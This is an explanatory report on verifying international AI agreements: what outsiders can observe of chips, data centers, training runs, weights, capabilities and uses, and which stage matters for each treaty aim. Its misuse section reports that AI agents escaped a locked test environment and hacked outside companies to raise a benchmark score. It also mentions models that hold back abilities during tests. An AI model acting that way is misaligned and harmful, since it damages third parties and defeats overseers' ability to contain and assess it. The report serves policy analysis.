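# What can be seen and what matters: the inverse relation between observability and capability relevance in AI verification

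## The stages of AI development and what outsiders can see of each

Verifying an international AI agreement means finding out whether the states that signed it are complying. It might cap the size of the models that companies train, or forbid the release of a model before it has passed certain tests. A government that limits its own laboratories in this way will want to know that its rivals are doing the same, and Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the prospects of many agreements depend on this. They call the party that has to show its compliance the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier, though one state will often be both.

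AI production is a long chain that starts with some of the largest industrial plants in the world and ends with the behavior of software. This makes AI hard to verify, because foreign governments can observe the early stages fairly well but worry mostly about how the software behaves.

### From the factory to the user

The chain begins in factories that print circuits onto silicon wafers to make AI chips, processors built for the enormous volume of simple arithmetic that AI requires. The best known is Nvidia's H100. Analysts compare stocks of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing capacity. Owners install the chips by the thousand in data centers, buildings with the power, cooling and networking to run them together. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap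 and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements.

In a data center, or across several at once, a developer carries out a training run. The chips work through a large body of text or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers over and over until its outputs improve. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second. The two are easy to confuse, and proposed rules use both. An H100 manages roughly $10^{15}$ FLOP per second at the precision common in training, though in practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 percent of full speed is a fair assumption. If 10,000 of them run for thirty days, or about 2.6 million seconds, the total comes to

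$$10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (2.6 \times 10^6) \approx 10^{25} \text{ FLOP.}$$

That is the amount of training computation above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

The run produces a file of weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, a shorter round of training that shapes its behavior. Once someone loads the weights onto chips, the model has capabilities, meaning it can do things like write working software or plan a chemical synthesis with some degree of reliability. Uses are what people and institutions then do with the model. Running a trained model is called inference. It has become more important with "reasoning" models, which work through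 a problem at length before they answer, so the same weights can perform better or worse depending on how much computation the user allows.

### Seeing alone and seeing with consent

Observability is how reliably an outside state can detect and measure something, with or without the owner's consent. Capability relevance is how much the state can learn from that thing about the AI abilities an agreement is concerned with. Under an agreement about biological weapons, for example, a test showing that a model can design a pathogen has as much capability relevance as anything could, but almost no observability if the model has never left its developer's servers. An outside state can much more easily establish how many chips are in the building where the developer trained the model, but would learn little from that about whether the model can design a pathogen.

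How much outsiders can see depends heavily on consent. Arms controllers use the term national technical means for the monitoring a state does by itself, such as satellite imaging and signals interception. Cooperative verification covers checks that need the prover's agreement, such as inspections and on-site meters and cameras. Even similar methods can differ in whether they need consent. A satellite needs nobody's permission, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, but a drone needs access to the airspace, and searching electricity records for suspicious loads requires the utility's help.

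A state acting alone can learn little about what a rival's chips are computing. Harack and colleagues grant that espionage and cyberattacks can reveal important facts, but doubt that any state could rely on them for a steady, detailed view of all the computations in a rival's data centers. A verifier with access could in principle learn much more, though much of the equipment for this does not exist yet. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), such a verifier could confirm that a declared model came out of the declared training run, that its test results are genuine, and that the known data centers have no large block of computing time unaccounted for.

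| Stage | Visible from outside | Visible with access | What a state learns about a model's abilities | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Buildings, purchases of machinery, suppliers | Output and type of chips | A ceiling on future computing capacity | Who will get the chips, and for what |
| Chips | Sales, imports, the owners of most large stocks | Exact numbers and locations | How much computation an owner could carry out | Smuggled stock; the split between AI and other work |
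| Data centers | Site, cooling plant, power supply | Chips, network layout, electricity use | The largest training run the site could host alone | Whether it trains models, serves customers or does something else |
| Training runs | Little beyond announcements and leaks | Total FLOP, code, data | The rough scale of the model | How good the data and methods were; later fine-tuning |
| Weights | Nothing, unless the developer publishes them | Whether two copies are the same model | A great deal, once someone runs and tests them | Abilities nobody has tested; other copies |
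| Capabilities | Test results, if the model is on public offer | Results on agreed tests, for secret models too | What the model can do at least | Abilities that the tests missed or the model held back |
| Uses | Public products, traces of attacks | Records of requests and outputs | What the model does in practice | Use of other copies elsewhere |

### Why the pattern arises

Factories for the most advanced chips cost tens of billions of dollars, take years to build and depend on lithography machines that only one company makes. These factories are few, and everyone in the industry knows where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today and expect it to remain so for some years.

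Chips are already harder to follow because they move, and it is easier to establish who owns them than where they are. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. The facilities it had identified, in a search limited to large ones, held 15 percent of all the chips. Satellites can find large data centers by their cooling equipment, but they become unreliable below about 10 megawatts. A building's purpose is harder to identify, because a cryptocurrency mine is also full of processors and has a large, flat demand for electricity. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 such mines in the United States, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts.

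Photographs can show the outside of a data center but not what its chips are doing. The same chips can train a model or serve one to customers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a verifier using power readings and similar signals would struggle to distinguish such activities if a well-resourced state were trying to disguise them. A developer can also spread one training run over several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so that no single building is large enough to reveal the run.

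Weights are files, so they can be copied exactly and easily while the original stays where it was. A verifier who has found one copy therefore cannot tell how many others exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that nobody can recall or patch weights after a developer has published them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, recommends computing power as a point of control because it is physical and countable and a government can withhold it, whereas data and algorithms spread by copying.

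A capability is a disposition that shows only when someone tests or uses the model. Current methods cannot read it off the weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls methods for understanding the inner workings of frontier models inadequate for verification, and adds that even developers have trouble verifying many properties of their own models directly. Tests can show that a capability is present much more easily than they can show that it is absent. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can prove it has an AI ability by demonstrating it, just as it can prove it has a nuclear weapon by detonating one. To prove that it lacks the ability, it would have to produce a great deal of varied evidence, and a suspicious verifier could still ask about a model it had not seen.

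Uses are even harder to observe, because inference can run anywhere that has a copy of the weights and enough chips. Scher and Thiergart see promise in security strong enough to keep the weights inside one data center. This would make uses observable by confining them to a building that the verifier could watch closely.

While observability falls along the chain, capability relevance rises because each step adds something that the previous step did not settle. Chips need data and algorithms before they yield a model, and neither of those has a physical footprint. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of FLOP. Developers can also transfer ability from one model to another through distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how a company could train a "teacher" model above a legal threshold, never release it, and use it to train a smaller model that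 stays below the threshold. The smaller model gains some of the teacher's ability while its own FLOP count looks harmless. Counting all the chips would still capture the teacher's computation, but someone who looked only at the declared run for the product would miss it.

Inputs and tests also give different kinds of knowledge. A count of chips gives an upper limit on what a state could be doing, though this limit is only as good as the estimate of the state's algorithms, while a successful test gives a lower limit on what a model can do. A treaty negotiator wants assurance that no model in the other country can do some particular thing, and neither method quite provides it. Even a verified score is not enough, because, as Baker and colleagues stress, it takes a separate analysis to tell whether staying under a given number of FLOP or a given score on a risk test addresses the danger that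 prompted the rule.

### The inverse relation and the dispute it causes

If the stages are numbered from 1 (chip factories) to 7 (uses), the inverse relation is the claim that observability falls and capability relevance rises as the number goes up. The definitions of the two terms don't require this, and warships were a counterexample. Harack and colleagues note that the naval treaties of the early twentieth century did without cooperative verification because governments thought it infeasible to hide a naval buildup. The ships the treaties limited were ones anyone could count. Nuclear arms control was closer to the AI case, because for years the parties counted missile launchers when they could not count warheads.

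The claim is empirical, so it could be wrong about the order of the stages, and in places it is. A large data center is easier to find by satellite than a crate of chips in transit, although chips come earlier in the chain. When a company sells access to a model, any foreign government can open an account and test it, even if the company guards the weights closely.

The steepness of the fall is equally open to dispute and matters more for policy. If training FLOP closely predicted abilities, a verifier could check only the physical inputs and lose little. At present the link looks weak. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would make training illegal above a set total, which ranges from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP. Some of that thousandfold gap must come from differences in tolerance for risk, but some probably comes from uncertainty about what abilities a given amount of computation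 produces. The fall would also be less steep if monitors could report what chips were computing without leaking secrets. They would make the later stages far easier to see, but only with the consent of those being monitored.

Researchers disagree about where to concentrate verification. Some would put most of the effort into tracking physical inputs such as factories, chips and data centers, because states cannot copy them and have trouble hiding them. Others would check computations, using devices and procedures that confirm what the chips in declared data centers are running. A third group would test what the models can do and watch what people do with them, since everything earlier in the chain is indirect evidence.

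Governments have not yet had to choose, because no treaty in force at the end of 2026 limits how capable an AI system a state may build. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but in November President Trump rejected global regulation of AI while President Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents agreed that month that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This pledge covers uses of AI, the last stage of the chain, and neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump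 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

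## How the aim of an agreement changes which stage matters most

How useful a chip count or a model test is to a state depends on the aim of the agreement. A government that wants to slow down the whole field needs to know how many chips its rivals own, but that number is almost irrelevant to a government that fears criminals have stolen one dangerous model.

Different goals also call for different checks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, gives three examples in its *Summary* of the work by Scher and Thiergart. To find out where chips are, inspectors have to count them or fit them with devices that confirm their location. To rule out large training runs, they need records of what the chips did and should re-run some of that work on hardware both sides trust. To certify a model's test results, they have to make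 sure nobody has swapped in a weaker model for the test.

Baker and colleagues focus more on what such checks have in common. They argue that, whatever the rule, a verifier mostly has to establish which models, data and code the prover used, and can then run the desired tests on them. But they limit their analysis to projects that occupy thousands of AI chips for months, so it applies to violations that need that much computing but not to those that need hardly any.

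### Slowing progress toward superintelligence

In July 2026, researchers at the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". According to Fortune (2026), a central concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over much of the work of designing their successors and each generation may build the next faster than people could. The signers worried about what would happen if such systems also had goals their developers never intended.

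An agreement for this purpose would probably limit the size of training runs and, like the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), restrict research that contributes to frontier AI. A violation would be a run above the limit or a forbidden research program. Both usually take a lot of computing, so data centers and the training runs inside them are the most informative stages to monitor. Chip factories matter nearly as much, because their output limits the size of future runs.

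The public's use of existing models is nearly useless as evidence of whether a developer is training a successor, since millions of people may ask its chatbot for recipes either way.

### One model's ability and a nation's capacity

A country's strength in AI depends on what one copy of its best model can do and on how many copies it can run. Suppose the model has a trillion weights and takes up two terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them can just hold the weights, and 32 leave some memory for running the model. At 32 chips per copy, a country with a million H100s could run about 31,000 copies, and a country with 100,000 could run about 3,100. The model would get the same test scores in both countries, but the first could do ten times as much work with it. A chip count would reveal the tenfold difference but not whether the model could do the work at all.

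The United States leads China by more in computing capacity than in the capability of its models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, while the United States would keep a large lead in total computing capacity. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts that lead at about ten to one. According to the Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use, China has 1.12 million frontier AI chips, between 5 and 6 percent of the world's total, but the owners of hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, are unknown. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan compared the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend that year with the $53 billion that Alibaba planned to invest in AI over three years.

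The two quantities are partly linked, because a country with spare chips can let a reasoning model compute for longer and get better answers.

Whether developing models or running them matters more would affect the design of a treaty. Harack and colleagues imagine two states convinced that only developing new models, not running existing ones, could shift power between them. These states could confine development to large data centers at known locations and let each other's armed forces run models in portable data centers at secret locations. If running many copies is itself a source of power, the same agreement would leave a large part of the danger unmonitored.

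### Warning rivals of a sudden lead

An agreement to give warning would let states build any AI system but require them to disclose a model far ahead of anything their rivals had. This aim makes military sense because states that see a rival about to gain a great deal of power may start a war to prevent it. Harack and colleagues count this danger among the main reasons for AI agreements. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported a first step in September 2026, when the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The White House said that their "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz.

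The best evidence of a sudden lead is how well unreleased models perform, in tests or in the developer's own work. Watching chip factories is nearly useless for detecting one, because factories take years to build, while a better algorithm can produce a jump in ability without any new construction. But a lead can also consist of running many more copies of a model, and to detect that, a verifier would do better to watch new data centers than to test models.

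### Keeping dangerous models from spreading

Dangerous models can spread to new actors, who either train their own or obtain a copy through theft, purchase or publication. Training takes a large cluster, so chip sales are good evidence of who might be able to do it. Harack and colleagues therefore expect controls on AI hardware to influence which actors can reach a given level of capability.

Tracking chip sales does little to help against copying. The 32 H100s in the example above draw about 32 kilowatts, roughly what 25 American homes use on average and far too little for satellites to pick out. The verifier needs to know how many copies of the weights exist, who holds them and how well the holders guard them. It needs to know this before a leak because fine-tuning takes little computing, and Harack and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to govern fully once weights have spread widely.

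The aim of an agreement also changes how complete an inspection has to be. Harack and colleagues ask how worried a verifier should be if a perfect monitoring system covers only 80 percent of a state's hardware, and answer that it depends on the political reasons for the agreement. Suppose that a state owns a million H100s and inspectors can account for 99 percent of them. By the estimate in the previous section, the missing 10,000 could perform about $10^{25}$ FLOP in a month, which would break the strictest proposed cap on training but not the loosest. If the inspectors account for 99.99 percent, the 100 missing chips would take more than eight years to do the same amount of computing, so a slowdown agreement could probably tolerate them, although they could still run three copies of a stolen model.

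### Preventing misuse

Here the violation is using a model, which may itself be legal, for something forbidden, such as breaking into a hospital's computers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Knowing how many chips the United States owns would not have helped anyone foresee this.

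Capability tests are of limited help because the same capability can serve both defense and attack. Harack and colleagues point out that a security specialist looking for weaknesses in a client's network may send a model exactly the same request as a criminal looking for a way in, and the model may be unable to tell them apart. A test can show that the model is able to find such weaknesses, but distinguishing defense from attack requires knowing the circumstances of use.

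Records of use can also miss a small violation. For models that run in data centers, Harack and colleagues suggest that the prover could commit itself to a complete record and the verifier could then pick a random part of it to check. If the verifier checks a fraction $p$ of all exchanges with the model and a violation takes $n$ exchanges, the chance of picking at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

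If the verifier checks 1 percent of exchanges, the sample has a 99 percent chance of including at least one from a campaign of 500, but only a 1 percent chance of including a single dangerous answer. Detection also depends on the reader recognizing the violation. Because even a little use might be enough to help create a biological or cyber weapon, Harack and colleagues conclude that verifiers may have to examine a large proportion of the model's use.

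Victims of attacks often notice them but usually cannot establish who was responsible, which makes it hard to accuse a state of violating an agreement.

### Limiting military use

The November pledge by Trump and Xi followed a similar one in 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though the think tank Brookings notes that this was not a formal agreement. If either pledge became a treaty, one machine could violate it by acting without a human decision. The evidence would be in that machine's software and its operators' orders. Monitoring chip factories and the size of training runs would be nearly useless, since a small model on a small processor may be enough to select a target.

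*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two missiles, one banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and one permitted, that looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the different patterns of neutrons their warheads gave off. But a drone that waits for an operator's command and one that doesn't may differ only in a few lines of code, with no physical difference for inspectors to measure.

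### The five aims against the seven stages

The grid gives a rough rating of how useful knowledge of each stage would be to a verifier who could get it. "High" means this knowledge would often do much to settle whether a state was complying.

| Aim | Chip factories | Chips | Data centers | Training runs | Weights | Capabilities | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | High | High | High | High | Little | Some | Some: the developer's own research |
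| Warn of a sudden lead | Little | Some | Some: many more copies | Some | Little | High | High: the developer's own research |
| Keep models from spreading | Little | Some: who could train one | Some: security of the site | Some | High | Some | Some |
| Prevent misuse | Little | Little | Some: identity of customers | Little | Some | Some | High |
| Limit military use | Little | Some: the processor in the weapon | Little | Little | Some | Some | High |

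Uses appear in the slowdown row because a developer can use its models for AI research. Thousands of copies running experiments for the next model would speed up progress before any new training run began. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by Amodo, a firm that builds verification equipment, includes a check on this among its examples, in which a company proves that the model it runs for internal AI research has passed agreed tests. Weights score low in the same row because a new copy of an old model does not advance the frontier.

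To limit the spread of models, a state could promise to keep every copy of the weights in a few secure data centers. Data centers also matter for preventing misuse, because many people rent their chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes rules that would require cloud companies to find out who their large customers are and what they plan to do, much as banks must. A customer turned away by one company could still split the work among several others.

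For military use, the entry for chips refers to the processor inside a weapon. Harack and colleagues suggest that a state could show a device lacks the computing power, memory or electricity for full autonomy. Inspectors would need access to the device, but they would be examining hardware.

The inverse relation is weak for an agreement to slow AI development, because chip factories and large data centers are among the easiest things to see and are also highly relevant, as long as better algorithms do not let a small stock of chips do the work of a large one. The relation is mixed for a warning agreement, because observing new data centers can reveal a lead in quantity but not a lead in quality. It holds much better for agreements on misuse and military use, where relevance is concentrated at the end of the chain. For agreements on the spread of models, relevance peaks at the weights instead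 of rising steadily along the chain, and a stolen copy is harder to see than a later attack that uses it.

### Which agreements states could verify

Harack and colleagues sort possible AI agreements into five families and judge whether states could verify an example of each. The ratings date from July 2025, and those in the right-hand column assume five years of serious effort.

| Family | Example | If implemented today | After five years of effort |
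|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources | Work toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules on computations in data centers | No | Yes |
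| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Transfers are limited by the risk that the recipient will use the chips or knowledge against the state that gave them away. Pooling works better because a joint institution normally gives its members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the pooled resources.

The rating for data center rules moves from "no" to "yes" because the obstacles are largely missing equipment and the work of installing it. Harack and colleagues think that a crash program could cover a few key data centers in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense effort. A data center stays in one place, so inspectors can examine its hardware and leave sensors behind. A jointly controlled facility can check the prover's records while keeping them secret. The "yes" is also meant to hold under difficult conditions,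 such as training runs spread over many sites and rapid improvement in algorithms, but it depends on states letting the equipment in.

Weapons lack most of these advantages. Almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it, so an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance could weaken the state that allowed it. The owner can load new software once the inspectors have left. Even if the weapon cannot fire by itself, a remote computer could send the command. Checks built into the weapon would use scarce computing power, and few armies would accept a weapon that shut itself down in combat after breaking a rule.

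A less ambitious option is for weapons to keep sealed records that investigators open later, perhaps years after a war. Harack and colleagues note that this would need no speculative technology. The owner would have to accept that a person or program would eventually read the records, and the other side would have to wait.

They favor agreements about the production of AI over agreements about its effects, partly because nobody yet knows how powerful AI will be. They cite research suggesting that states reach more robust bargains over the sources of power, such as coal and steel, than over weapons such as tanks. But they concede that rules on production are too blunt for some purposes. For example, a limit on training cannot stop a thief from using a model to find security flaws without also stopping a hospital from using it to find the same flaws.

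## The case for watching chips and data centers

People who want verification to focus on physical inputs argue that nobody can build a powerful general model without a great many chips, and that chips are the one ingredient a government can find, count and withhold. They accept that a chip count reveals little about any particular model.

### Four properties of computing power

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave the argument its standard form in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that four properties make computing power easier to govern than any other input to AI.

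Computing power is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building with an industrial supply of power and cooling. It is excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. A chip busy with one job also can't do another, whereas any number of people can use a published algorithm at once. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Computing power is also quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and each type of chip has a known speed and memory. Its supply chain is concentrated, so a government that wants to control it has to deal with only a few companies.

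Sastry and colleagues rate the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same four properties:

| Property | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

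These ratings are the judgments of researchers arguing for a focus on computing power, and a skeptic might dispute some of them. It is harder to dispute that the trained model, which governments most want to know about, is difficult both to detect and to measure.

Sastry and colleagues expected governments to regulate the use of models as well, but doubted that such rules would prevent the worst harms. Running one copy of a model may take only a few dozen chips, and a thief or a hostile state won't register it. Training is therefore the last stage at which a dangerous model is easy to detect.

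Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison were much gloomier in 2023. They wrote that nuclear weapons are tangible but "the essence of artificial intelligence is conceptual", and that its main advances happen in people's minds. That is a fair description of algorithms, but people still need a data center full of chips to turn their ideas into a leading model.

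### Who makes AI chips in 2026

An AI chip combines a logic chip, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data quickly enough to keep it busy. Manufacturers print the finest circuits on the logic chip with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and only the Dutch company ASML has ever sold one. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026).

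The later steps are almost as concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the two most advanced generations of logic chips that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* covers. It also controls nearly all of the advanced packaging, in which logic and memory sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory. In May 2026 all three had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reported that customers were offering to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. A shortage like this helps a verifier, because a large secret order would have to take supply from other customers.

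Buyers can still stock up before controls arrive. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped seven million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, shortly before new American export controls blocked such sales. An AI chip commonly carries four to eight stacks, so that month's shipments could supply around a million chips. An inspector who tracked only finished chips would miss such a stockpile.

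China is also trying to build its own supply chain, and it is furthest behind in lithography. A Chinese company showed a prototype EUV light source in October 2026, but its output was only 15 watts, and *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that China also has a prototype of a complete EUV machine, but that it has made no chips, and that even for the older deep-ultraviolet machines the target is five a year, against 130 at ASML. Low and colleagues use ASML's history to set the late 2030s as the starting point for any forecast of when China will have EUV machines on a commercial scale.

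Progress could be faster than that forecast if AI speeds up the engineering. Scher and Thiergart warn that highly capable AI systems might find other ways of making advanced chips, bypassing the plants that inspectors watch. China can make some AI chips without EUV, so inspectors would need access to Chinese plants as well as TSMC's.

### Following a chip from the factory to the rack

Scher and Thiergart describe a tracking system that needs no new technology, and the draft treaty that Scher later wrote with three colleagues at MIRI turns it into detailed rules. For a new chip it would work roughly like this:

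1. Inspectors monitor the plants that make the logic chips and memory and those that package, test and assemble them. Fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced chips. To catch secret production, inspectors could put instruments on the machines or look for undeclared purchases of materials.
2. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity that is hard to forge. One idea is to use tiny accidental differences between chips as fingerprints, though nobody has yet settled how to do this cheaply.
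3. Buyers and sellers enter every transfer in a registry. Under the draft treaty they would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the shipment.
4. When the chips reach a declared data center, inspectors check a random sample against the registry. Cameras and guarded exits then make it difficult to take any away.
5. The state updates its register every 90 days. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have overseen its destruction, so nobody can report chips as scrap and quietly keep them.

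Future chips might report their own location. A server at a known location would send the chip a signal and time the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second can be at most 150 kilometers away. The chip would sign its answer with a secret key, but an owner who extracted the key could have another device answer instead. Scher and Thiergart think that chips secure enough to resist a capable state are at least two years off, whereas inspectors could start counting chips right away if governments let them in.

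They prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden buildings partly because a state that already has the chips could divide them among sites too small to stand out. They also note that most data centers have nothing to do with AI, which accounted for less than a fifth of the electricity data centers used in 2024. A rule that opened every large data center to inspection would cover classified government networks, just to check whether there were AI chips inside. Finally, they argue that the chip supply chain is narrow enough for inspectors to start counting chips before they disperse. They would still use satellites and informants to look for secret sites, but the agreement would not depend on finding them.

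Tracking is vulnerable to small losses, which add up. If manufacturers shipped ten million H100-equivalents a year and smugglers diverted one in a thousand, 10,000 would be missing after a year. That would be enough to break the strictest proposed cap on training if one group held them all. The registry would therefore have to be more accurate than most customs systems.

### A treaty built around chips

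*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would create a coalition led jointly by the United States and China. Within 120 days, every member would have to bring all clusters of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Large data centers could stay where they are, under their current owners. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

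The number 16 comes from the treaty's ban on training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. At the reduced numerical precision that some developers now use for training, an H100 can perform about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second. If 16 of them run at half of full speed, reaching the ban takes

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times (2 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.5} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds,}$$

or about two years. The same chips would need only a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP, the level above which a run requires approval, so small violations would remain possible. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few private individuals own that many.

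The rules for production are stricter than those for trade. If inspectors cannot track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but both the United States and China would have to consent to any transfer of chipmaking machinery. Machinery is treated differently because a factory could keep supplying a country long after it had left the agreement, while chips are useful for only a few years. The coalition could also cap the number of chips made each year, to limit what a departing member could do quickly.

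The draft treaty is probably the most ambitious proposal for controlling hardware, but even it cannot rely on counting chips alone. It tries to ensure that nobody has enough hardware for a banned run outside the declared facilities. Those facilities have more than enough, so inspectors also have to check what the chips there are doing, or keep them switched off when they cannot check. The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms would weaken a limit expressed in FLOP.

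### Which parts hold up when less computing is enough

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of such agreements into three tasks for governments: stopping anyone from acquiring new chips outside the control system, finding capacity that is already hidden, and preventing monitored facilities from escaping control and breaking the rules. They then ask what happens to each task if the computing needed for a violation falls.

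| Task | When it arises | If less computing is enough for a violation | Last resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop uncontrolled acquisition | Throughout the agreement | Chip tracking and trade controls hold up; control of factories weakens | Halt chip production |
| Find hidden capacity | Mainly at the start, if no new chips leak out | Becomes infeasible first | None as reliable; whistleblowers may help |
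| Prevent escape from monitoring | Throughout the agreement | Holds up, at a higher cost | Cut the power to the facility |

Controls on chip acquisition and escape would still work if violations required fewer chips, because they apply to each chip individually. A registry that can track 100,000 chips can track 100 just as well, although more people could commit a violation with 100 and enforcement would cost more. Secret chip factories would become more practical if violators could use fewer or simpler chips. But the factories would still be larger and easier to notice than the data centers they supplied, so the search for hidden data centers would fail before factory controls did. As a hidden facility shrinks, it looks more like an ordinary building, and there are more ordinary buildings to confuse it with.

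Both favorable verdicts depend on drastic remedies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect escape to be preventable partly because inspectors could shut a facility down completely, and acquisition partly because governments could halt AI chip production. They assess only technical feasibility and assume that states have put the controls in place. A government that depended on its data centers for tax revenue and military planning might refuse to switch them off over an ambiguous meter reading.

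They conclude that if hidden capacity stays hidden, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". They found that most existing proposals still give more attention to preventing escape than to the other two tasks. But they don't recommend putting all research into detection, because progress there may be harder.

### Inputs as an upper bound

A limit on inputs such as chips also limits what anyone can build, though it does not reveal what anyone has built. The most serious objection to watching chips and data centers is therefore that it measures the wrong thing, since two laboratories with the same chips can produce very different models, and one may produce only weather forecasts. Even so, a verifier who knows how many chips a state has can calculate the most computation they could perform in a given time. The state cannot exceed this figure by hiding its code or purpose,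 so the verifier does not need the cooperation of the people writing the code.

The bound also applies before a model exists, because a shortage of chips can prevent the training run, while a test can find a dangerous ability only after someone has created it. The draft treaty's commentary concedes that it would be better to limit training based on the resulting model's abilities, but nobody can confidently predict these in advance.

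The bound applies to computation and is a less reliable guide to ability. The computing needed for a given ability falls every year, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit. This matters a great deal if the worry is a fixed ability, such as designing a pathogen. Sastry and colleagues argue that it matters less if the worry is who leads the field, because the most capable model at any moment is still likely to belong to someone with an exceptional number of chips. They also acknowledge that specialized models can do impressive things with little computing. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed far less than the leading general-purpose models.

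A limit on new training also does not remove the models that developers have already trained. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. The treaty would let people keep using these models and would forbid only large amounts of further training. The upper bound therefore works best for large general-purpose models that do not exist yet.

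### The chips already sold

Even for those models, the bound depends on knowing how many chips each state has, and manufacturers sold millions before anyone kept a register. The 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures are probably H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Most of this stock would be easy to register because a few companies own it. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

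Koopmanschap and Barten think something like a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after a thorough effort to trace their owners. In the worst case, a single violator would have all of them and could run them together. At the 40 percent of full speed assumed for the earlier estimates, they would perform about $10^{27}$ FLOP in a month, which is as much as the loosest proposed cap allows for a whole training run. A real violator would have far fewer chips, but would not need many to break the strictest cap. To be sure that nobody could secretly reach $10^{24}$ FLOP within a year, inspectors would have to ensure that no violator had more than about 80 H100s, out of a world stock of 20 million.

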